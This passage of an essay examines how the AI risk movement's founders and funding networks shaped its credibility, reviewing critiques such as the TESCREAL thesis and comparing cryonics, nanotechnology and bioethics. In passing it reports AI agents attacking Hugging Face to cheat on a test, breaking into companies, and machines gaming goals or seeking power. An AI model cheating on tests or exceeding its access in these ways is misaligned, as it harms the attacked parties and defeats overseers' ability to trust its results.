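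Torres's answer to this is that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. The quote appears in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. The two groups may hope for the same future, but if people with the same hopes can either fear AGI or laugh at the fear, the hopes don't explain who accepts AI risk, and discrediting those hopes doesn't tell us which group is right.

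### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro cite the TESCREAL thesis to help explain why safety researchers neglect racism. They based their predictions about that neglect on the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, and in 2025 they overtook papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

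| Share of papers that | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This separation is partly a result of how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers, as they acknowledge. They counted work on social bias in language models as ethics unless its authors treated bias mainly as a problem of advanced AI. They also checked the wording of the abstracts separately. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others had found that filters meant to remove toxic language harm speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this harm as a matter of ethics,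 even though a safety measure had caused it.

The neglect is real, but the study doesn't show that eugenics or transhumanism caused it. Silva and Oduro did not ask the papers' authors what they believed, or measure how often machine-learning papers on other subjects mention harm to people. Such mentions might be just as rare in those papers. About 97 per cent of the safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so their authors may have followed the habits of those fields.

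Another of their results fits the thesis poorly. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or ways to control a model that can't be trusted. If belief in an apocalypse were shaping the field's research, there should be far more of these papers. Some of the missing work may be on company websites and internet forums, which the study left out.

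### The alarm and the industry

Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, also found rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists both among the people developing AI and among those warning about it. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky and DeepMind's early funding show that this is accurate. This overlap is a good reason to ask whether a company's warnings serve its own interests, but the warnings could still be correct.

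Grba (2025), an artist and researcher, goes further in *Insidious Imaginaries* and connects predictions about superintelligence with science fiction, religious longing and charlatanism. He also objects to Bostrom's argument, seeing no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its "ultimate purpose". Bostrom did not claim that it would. He relied on instrumental convergence, which implies only that a machine might seek control as a means to some other goal.

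Critics can also challenge the argument for AI risk without mentioning its origins. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for example, questions the reasons for expecting AI to seek power. If those reasons fail, the case for longtermism weakens too, because many longtermists name AI as the leading threat to humanity this century. Spending money on poverty, global health or climate change would then be more attractive. A philosopher who wants to discredit longtermism therefore has a good reason to refute the argument for AI risk, but that argument could still be sound if longtermism were discredited.

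### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four Princeton colleagues investigated how the people who work on AI safety are connected. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines four things these people do: building a community through web forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. Ahmed explained in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that the team began with the FTX Future Fund's grants.

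They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. A typical member might join a student group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums and then take a job at an AI company. Members post research on the forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's work. Many have moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence what others think about AI.

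Their donors pay for much more than research. On the podcast, Ahmed mentioned grants of about $20 million distributed through America's National Science Foundation, as well as think tanks and polling organisations. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she added that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential figures in AI come from AI safety. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names Open Philanthropy as the largest donor to one such fellowship. These grants give the donors a way to influence the news, but showing that they have done so would require comparing the fellows' reporting with that of similar journalists.

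A study that begins with one donor's grants is likely to find people who know one another. The FTX fund chose organisations that appealed to effective altruists, so researchers who shared their concern about AI but avoided their circle were less likely to appear. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine in depth other groups concerned about AI, so it is hard to tell how unusual this one is. Economists and physicists also share donors, read the same books and recruit students.

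*What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by a group of doctoral students in the social sciences, used a different kind of evidence and reached a different conclusion. The students mapped who had written with whom in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They thought the field looked less like a unified community than a place where people from different institutions trade with one another. Universities were more central than the AI companies, and a few researchers with several affiliations linked the rest. The students were still asking readers to check their data. Their method would also miss connections through donors and forums, so both studies could be right about different parts of the field.

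Ahmed said that most of the people she interviewed were earnest, that not all were effective altruists or longtermists, and that many seemed to be looking for a community where they could discuss these ideas "without being stigmatized". If she is right, the old stigma helped create the insularity that critics now hold against the field. People who expected ridicule from colleagues built their own forums, charities and training programmes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by doing this they escaped academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths.

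### When an argument's origin matters

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Whether Chalmers's three premises are true doesn't depend on who states them. But few people can check every step of an argument about machines that don't exist yet, so they rely partly on experts. It is then reasonable to ask how those experts formed their opinions.

Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans in the next decade. Nobody can observe this probability or calculate it from past cases, so whether a listener accepts his estimate depends almost entirely on how far they trust him. He knows the technology well, but he used to work at MIRI, so his opinion is not independent of the founders'.

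An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that an expert would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent if it weren't. An alarm is then four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

| What the listener hears | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|
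| Nothing | 10% |
| One expert raises the alarm | 31% |
| Two experts raise it independently | 64% |
| The second expert only repeats the first | 31% |
| The expert belongs to a group that admits only worried people | 10% |

The last row is an extreme case, because everyone in such a group would raise the alarm whether or not the danger was real. The AI safety community isn't that closed, but it attracts people who are already worried, and those who stop believing in the danger tend to leave. A hundred similar estimates from its members should therefore count for much less than a hundred independent ones. Sceptics are subject to a similar selection effect. Researchers who thought AI might kill everyone would be less likely to choose a career making it more powerful, so those who did were more likely to think the danger small.

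Other claims need much less trust. Singularitarians warned that a machine rewarded for reaching a goal would find unintended ways to reach it. Anyone with a computer can test this by training a small program to earn points and watching whether it cheats. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a much larger scale when they attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Someone who despises transhumanism can examine what the agents did and reach the same conclusion as Yudkowsky.

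A small experiment can't show that a cheating machine would kill everyone, though. To conclude that, a person must also believe that machines will become much more capable, that they will keep pursuing the wrong goals, and that people won't be able to stop them. The evidence for these claims is less direct, and expert opinion matters more. The movement's origins should therefore have little effect on whether we believe that AI systems cheat, and more effect on how much weight we give its members' estimates of extinction risk.

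Origins can also influence which evidence people collect. Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in substance. He classified the papers alone, and the sample is too small to give a precise rate, but independent checking is clearly uncommon. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter, finds that donors prefer technical questions to social ones and get little useful feedback, because the harm they want to prevent lies in the future. A donor could therefore fund work based on a wrong theory for years.

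Finally, origins can explain whose interests a field's researchers neglect. Pueyo thought the singularitarians had overlooked economic harm, and Silva and Oduro found that safety researchers rarely mention particular groups. These are good reasons to widen the field's membership and research, but they aren't evidence that the danger researchers do study is imaginary.

### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

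Defenders of the case for AI risk reply that some of its most prominent advocates never belonged to the singularitarian movement. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all built their reputations in mainstream AI and did not need the approval of the movement's founders.

Hinton's and Bengio's testimony is more independent than Hubinger's, but not completely so. New AI systems changed both men's minds, but Hinton explained the danger with instrumental convergence, an idea from the founders' circle. He saw the machines' progress for himself, but his account of where it could lead was partly borrowed. He was well qualified to judge that account, though, and as a former sceptic he was not looking for reasons to agree with it.

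Russell had raised the question in print more than twenty years before Open Philanthropy helped to pay for his research centre at Berkeley. A critic could cite the grant to place him in the network too, but it can't be why he first raised the question.

Hinton's priorities also complicate the claim that TESCREAL beliefs explain the neglect of present harms. Silva and Oduro quote him as saying that machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" would be a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They find this ranking typical of a movement with eugenic roots. Hinton reached it without that background, perhaps because anyone who thinks extinction is likely will rank it above most other problems.

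The security researcher Sella Nevo gave a simpler defence in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Until recently, he said, effective altruists were one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so it is unsurprising that experienced people in the field have connections with them. He is right that such a connection proves little about any one person. But the same history means that the public can consult few veteran experts who learned the subject elsewhere.

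### The founders' book

Yudkowsky is no longer an obscure blogger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Soares in September 2025, became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its endorsers included two people not known as singularitarians, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry.

Many reviewers were less impressed. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared reading the book to being locked in a room with annoying students trying mushrooms for the first time. The science writer Adam Becker titled his review in *The Atlantic* "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Clara Collier, an editor of the magazine *Asterisk* who knew the rationalist literature well, thought the authors could have argued their case more carefully.

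The response to the book shows that Yudkowsky's history did not stop him from reaching readers or winning respectable support. It is harder to say whether a different author would have persuaded more people. Another writer might have avoided the manner that Marche joked about, but Collier criticized the book's reasoning. The title alone would have provoked ridicule from anyone who thought extinction unlikely. But the book convinced Greg Casar, and some of the politicians who sought out Soares in September 2026 may have known his name because of it.

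Supporters also argued in 2026 that the safety movement needed ordinary members. According to Ahmed on Overthink, the field had mostly attracted people from a few disciplines, including computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy. They suited an institute trying to solve a technical problem, but a campaign for new laws needs voters in every district. Most Americans already thought AI might be deadly, so such a campaign would not have to start by teaching them the theory, but it might have to make them feel welcome in a community with its own vocabulary, favourite blogs and unusual history.

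### Violence and the radical flank

A more serious charge against the founders is that their language encourages violence. In a *TIME* essay in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Critics accused him of inciting terrorism. He answered that he wanted states to enforce a treaty, as they enforce other laws, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and would not work. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of an alleged threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI.

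One alleged threat is not enough to show that the founders' words caused anything. But a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone could easily conclude that he has the right to stop it by force. He could conclude this from Hinton's warnings as well as from Yudkowsky's, so the risk of violence comes from the scale of the predicted harm and has little to do with transhumanism. Advocates who believe the prediction can't honestly play it down, but they can say clearly and often that violence would be wrong.

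Extreme advocates may help moderate ones, because people who have heard an extreme group's demands or seen its methods find a moderate group more reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call this the positive radical flank effect. In the negative effect, the extremists discredit everyone on their side.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The experimenters varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

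Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

Neither experiment concerned AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have a radical aim, an international ban, but they pursue it with books, interviews and meetings with politicians. In the experiments, a group with a radical aim but moderate tactics did nothing for the moderates, and Yudkowsky rejects the tactics that did help them. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had also found in 2020 that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out, so such tactics could help a moderate group while harming its cause.

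The effect also depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Simpson and his colleagues described two separate organisations to every participant. In the 2000s, most outsiders heard about AI risk, immortality and Kurzweil's forecasts together, and hardly any moderate group existed that could look reasonable beside the singularitarians. By September 2026, the public could compare Soares's proposed ban with Amodei's call for a slower pace and outside evaluators. Amodei may have seemed more moderate as a result, but nobody has repeated the experiment with groups concerned about AI.

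## What happened to other fields with disreputable founders?

We can't know how AI risk would have fared with more respectable founders, but other fields also began with outsiders, some of whom met open hostility from established scientists. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined several young fields for Open Philanthropy, which was then working out how to support AI risk research.

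Muehlhauser had run the Singularity Institute, and then MIRI, before he worked for the funder. He looked for cases in histories of philanthropy and asked colleagues for suggestions. He mostly chose fields that resembled AI risk in mid-2016 and had useful written histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly. For the others, including cryonics and nanotechnology, he read or skimmed a few sources and wrote down his impressions, which he warned were even more likely to be mistaken.

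He also had a stake in the answer. At the institute he had replaced most of the outreach with research, and his explanation of why cryonics and nanotechnology stalled implies that this was the right decision.

### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Robert Ettinger made the case for it in his popular 1964 book, *The Prospect of Immortality*. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of low temperatures on living things, were the scientists best placed to help.

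*Cold War* (Darwin 1991) describes in detail how cryonicists and cryobiologists fell out. Mike Darwin was a leading cryonicist who called himself one of the "generals" in the conflict and advised readers to treat his history with suspicion. He says relations were friendly at first. When the Cryonics Society of New York suddenly had its first body to freeze in July 1968, it telephoned Arthur Rowe, a cryobiologist, who gave practical advice. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, took a grant from the society and wrote a column for its newsletter.

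By early 1970, according to Darwin, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonicists' scientific advisory board to resign. Karow believed that he had lost a place on the editorial board of the field's journal because of his connection with cryonics, and said he had "learned his lesson". Rowe became one of the sternest critics of cryonics and liked to repeat the joke that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow.

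The Society for Cryobiology made the exclusion formal in September 1982. Its new bylaws let the governors, by a two-thirds vote, reject or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation". In 1985 the board told the journal's editor not to publish two abstracts by cryonicists about experiments on cooling dogs. Darwin says the work had nothing to do with cryonics and that they had already presented it at the society's annual meeting.

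Peter Mazur, one of the society's directors, explained the policy in a letter to its lawyer the following year. He thought cryonics had no scientific validity and disliked that its practitioners charged for it. He also feared that association with the "body-freezers" would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away. He was not very worried about people who supported cryonics privately and otherwise behaved like ordinary cryobiologists. The society was therefore guarding against stigma by association at least as much as a mistaken belief, and Karow's experience is a clear case of Price's reputation trap.

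Much of this record comes from cryonicists. Darwin relied on private conversations, leaked letters and anonymous informants, one of whom told him that the society's president had threatened to boycott a manufacturer unless it stopped selling storage vessels to cryonicists. Cryonics (1982), the movement's own magazine, covered the new bylaws as they were being drafted and told readers that the society's leaders would "stop at nothing". The rule itself, however, is printed in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995). The society removed it in December 2017. Its 2018 statement leaves the choice to individuals but calls cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

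Even independent scholars depend on cryonicists for documents. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016), a sociology dissertation, drew on archives that outsiders can rarely see. Darwin opened his collection to Shoffstall, and so did Max More, the Extropian who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit and by then ran a cryonics organisation.

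Shoffstall's history suggests another reason for the bad reputation. The Cryonics Society of New York collapsed in 1974, and in 1979 nine abandoned bodies turned up, thawed and decomposed, in a cryonics vault at Chatsworth, California. The pressure on the scientific advisers began long before this scandal, but the formal ban came three years after it, when cryobiologists had a better reason than snobbery to keep their distance.

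### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, proposed molecule-sized machines that would put atoms in place one at a time. These "assemblers" would be able to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He described the idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981 and presented it to the public in 1986 in *Engines of Creation*, a book that also discussed AI and life extension. That year he co-founded the Foresight Institute, which later reported the Singularity Institute's tax exemption.

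The historian McCray describes in *California Dreamin'* how programmers and software entrepreneurs took up the idea and paid for much of its promotion. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, wrote the introduction to *Engines of Creation* and supervised Drexler's doctorate. Laboratory scientists were less impressed. Nobody could build Drexler's machines with existing tools, he did no traditional laboratory research, and magazines gave him a lot of attention. By the early 1990s he was attracting both praise and scorn from other scientists.

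The publicity had also come before any technical scrutiny. In 1990 a magazine printed a debate between Garfinkel and Drexler about whether the machines could work. Its editors introduced the debate with relief, because critiques of the science had until then been "nonexistent in the public discourse".

Public money for nanotechnology went to people other than Drexler. In January 2000 President Clinton announced a national programme of nanotechnology research, whose planners had largely ignored him. (Muehlhauser mistakenly credits the programme to George W. Bush in 2003, which bears out his warning about the quicker studies.) Jones (2011), a physicist who took part in these disputes, explains in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that the money gave researchers in existing fields a reason to call their work nanotechnology. They included chemists who made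 tiny particles and physicists who built very small electronic devices.

Jones rejects the simple story that these scientists stole Drexler's word. A Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, had coined it in 1974 for very precise machining, and the existing fields had their own achievements and leaders. But Jones credits Drexler with making the word famous, and thinks some popular histories make a serious mistake by leaving him out. He traces the omission to Drexler's ambiguous status. Drexler had impressive qualifications but never became part of any of the relevant scientific communities, and he was closely associated with cryonics and transhumanism.

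The best-known attack came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist and the programme's leading scientific spokesman. He wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", and he and Drexler debated the point in *Chemical and Engineering News* in December 2003. The Foresight Institute claims that Smalley wanted to dismiss the fears that Bill Joy had raised in *Wired* because they threatened government funding. The institute sided with Drexler, so its account of Smalley's motives is weak evidence. If it is right, a leading scientist rejected the founder's vision partly because it frightened people, and AI researchers would have had the same motive.

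*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the debate as part of a political struggle over who could speak for nanotechnology, with funding and legislation at stake. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, politicians voted for the funding with his molecular factories in mind, not the stain-resistant trousers that the industry was selling. If so, Drexler helped win public support for a field that then largely rejected him.

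AI companies similarly adopted the word "alignment", but leaders in AI eventually took up the founders' warning as well. By contrast, Muehlhauser found in 2017 that Drexler's assemblers still had not attracted significant funding or scientific attention after more than thirty years of advocacy.

### Outreach before research

Muehlhauser thought that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had made the same two mistakes. They wrote for a broad public before they had done much scientific work, and were dismissive of scientists in the closest fields. Those scientists resented the attention given to people with little evidence, and some wrongly assumed that the attention brought in a lot of money. David Pegg, who was trying to preserve organs by freezing them, complained that the media ignored his "valuable, serious work" in favour of cryonics. The established scientists then kept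 the newcomers out, so the new fields lost the researchers and grants they could most easily have attracted.

He was very unsure whether any of this slowed the two fields down. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful.

The histories only partly fit his explanation. Drexler published in a leading journal five years before his popular book, although one theoretical paper gave chemists little to work on. Darwin insists that cryonicists criticised cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1970s and turned aggressive in the mid-1980s, after the ban. By his account, their hostility was a response to exclusion and could not have caused it, though he had an obvious reason to remember his own side favourably.

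AI risk fits this pattern well, since outreach came before research. The Singularity Institute ran public conferences for six years before its first mathematical workshop, and did not concentrate on research until 2013.

The charge of disparaging neighbouring scientists is harder to apply to people who warned about AI, because their warning was insulting however politely anyone delivered it. A cryonicist could praise a cryobiologist's work and ask for more of it, but someone warning about AI had to tell AI researchers that success in their life's work might kill everyone. More tactful or eminent founders would have faced the same difficulty, as Russell did when he tried to persuade machine learning researchers.

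AI researchers also never excluded the singularitarians the way cryobiologists excluded cryonicists. Many ignored or laughed at them, but the AAAI held an inquiry into their subject and later included MIRI's researchers in one of its workshops. A computer scientist who took an interest in AI risk had little to fear from professional societies compared with Karow, although informal disapproval could still have harmed a young researcher's career.

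A more systematic comparison tests whether scientific opposition matters. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten fields that each aimed to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing and AI. For each year of a field's history, they recorded which of 29 conditions held, such as having a prototype or a prestigious advocate. They judged that eight of the fields had become self-sustaining, meaning those fields could attract money and researchers without depending on a few particular backers.

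The two failures were Drexler's kind of nanotechnology and a programme to reverse ageing. Both faced opposition from mainstream scientists and had no early prototypes, whereas all eight successful fields had prototypes and faced no such opposition by the time they became self-sustaining. Because the two failures had both problems, they don't show which problem held them back. Snodin also suspects that he and Kinniment picked these two because they knew the effective altruist, rationalist and futurist communities, where people talk about ambitious projects that other scientists reject.

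Most of the successful fields had no prestigious advocate, which is some evidence that AI risk didn't need more eminent founders. But critics of the singularitarians can reply that disreputable founders do harm by provoking scientific opposition, which none of the successful fields faced at that stage.

The importance of prototypes is easier to apply to AI risk, where a prototype would be a machine that pursues a goal in a way its makers did not intend. Researchers could build small examples by 2016, and the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was a large one. Cryonicists never had a revived patient to show, and Drexler never had an assembler.

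### Bioethics

Bioethics is the best example for those who defend outsiders. For decades doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics in the United States, but they gave it little attention. Muehlhauser, citing the medical ethics historian Baker, notes that from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its principles by his own conscience. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics.

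By then, doctors faced questions they could not settle by private conscience. Surgeons had begun to transplant hearts, and the public had learned of scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors did not want to spend time on the ethics, but theologians, philosophers and lawyers did, and some made it a full-time job. Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the first major institute, the Hastings Center, in 1969. The second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars within three years.

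When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these outsiders had already done the work, and officials treated them as the experts. They had also written the textbook that medical schools needed. By 1984, 84 per cent of the schools required an ethics course. The share of hospitals with an ethics committee rose from about 4 per cent in a 1983 survey to 60 per cent two years later. Many doctors were annoyed to lose control of a subject they considered their own.

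Baker's comparison with Europe makes the profession's neglect of medical ethics look like the decisive reason outsiders took over the subject. European doctors had the same new machines and dilemmas, but their professional bodies had kept their authority over medical ethics, and outsiders stayed on the margins. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities and gave bioethicists no part in any major decision.

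This supports the claim that outsiders take up problems that a profession neglects. In 2000 AI researchers were doing about as little on loss of control as American doctors had done on ethics. But the European example shows that insiders can deal with a difficult subject themselves, as critics of the singularitarians believe AI researchers might have done. Insiders may also put their own interests ahead of those of the people affected, as when Britain's health service limited dialysis to younger patients without public debate.

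The founders of bioethics were also outsiders. Baker calls them "an oddball collection", but many had academic training, and the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations supported them. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Singularity Institute's budget for 2009 was about $500,000. Bioethics therefore shows what outsiders with money and ordinary respectability can do, but it is little evidence of how a field fares when its founders expect to live forever.

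Patients were also already in trouble, so judges and officials sought help within a few years. Similar demand for help with AI risk took much longer to develop. When members of Congress sought out Soares in September 2026, they did as American officials had done in the 1970s and turned to people who had been working on the problem before anyone in government wanted an answer.

Muehlhauser found a similar pattern in the rise of free-market economics. Friedrich Hayek and his allies spent decades developing their ideas while most governments ignored them, and had an alternative ready when inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. But Muehlhauser thought their ideas probably won mainly because big business expected to profit from them and supported them. Nobody stood to profit in that way from a warning that AI might be fatal.

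### The four fields compared

| | Cryonics | Molecular nanotechnology | Bioethics | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' standing | Mostly amateurs | An MIT-trained engineer with no place in the relevant sciences | Theologians, philosophers and lawyers with foundation money | A self-taught theorist and two internet entrepreneurs |
| Outreach or research first | Outreach | One journal paper, then outreach; a full technical book in 1992 | Scholarship | Mostly outreach; research became the priority in 2013 |
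| Attitude to neighbouring scientists | Friendly at first and hostile by the mid-1980s, according to Darwin; dismissive from early on, according to Muehlhauser | Dismissive, according to Muehlhauser | Took over questions that doctors considered theirs | Told AI researchers that their success could be fatal |
| Did insiders want the topic? | No, though a few took money for research | They wanted the word and the funding, not the assemblers | Not in America; yes in Europe | Few did until AI improved |
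| Outcome | About 250 people frozen in some fifty years; still outside medicine | Public money went to other research | A standard part of medical training and hospital practice | Leading researchers and some politicians accept the danger |

Four fields are too few to establish a rule, especially since Muehlhauser picked his cases partly because they resembled AI risk. The two that stalled, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, also weren't independent of each other. Both drew on the same Californian enthusiasts as the Singularity Institute, and each of the three probably made the others look worse. Jones lists cryonics among the associations that made people suspicious of Drexler.

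None of these cases involves the same idea with different founders, which is the comparison needed to judge whether the singularitarians helped or delayed the acceptance of AI risk. Baker's comparison of America with Europe comes closest, but the two differed in how the profession behaved.

AI differs from cryonics and molecular nanotechnology most in how fast it advanced. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built an assembler, so sceptics of those fields have never had to reconsider. In 2005, machines could barely interpret a camera image, but within about twenty years AI agents could write software and break into companies. Darwin predicted in 1991 that if anyone did learn to freeze and revive human organs, cryobiologists would only become more hostile to cryonics. His prediction remains untested, but Hinton and Bengio became more receptive to concerns about AI risk as AI improved.
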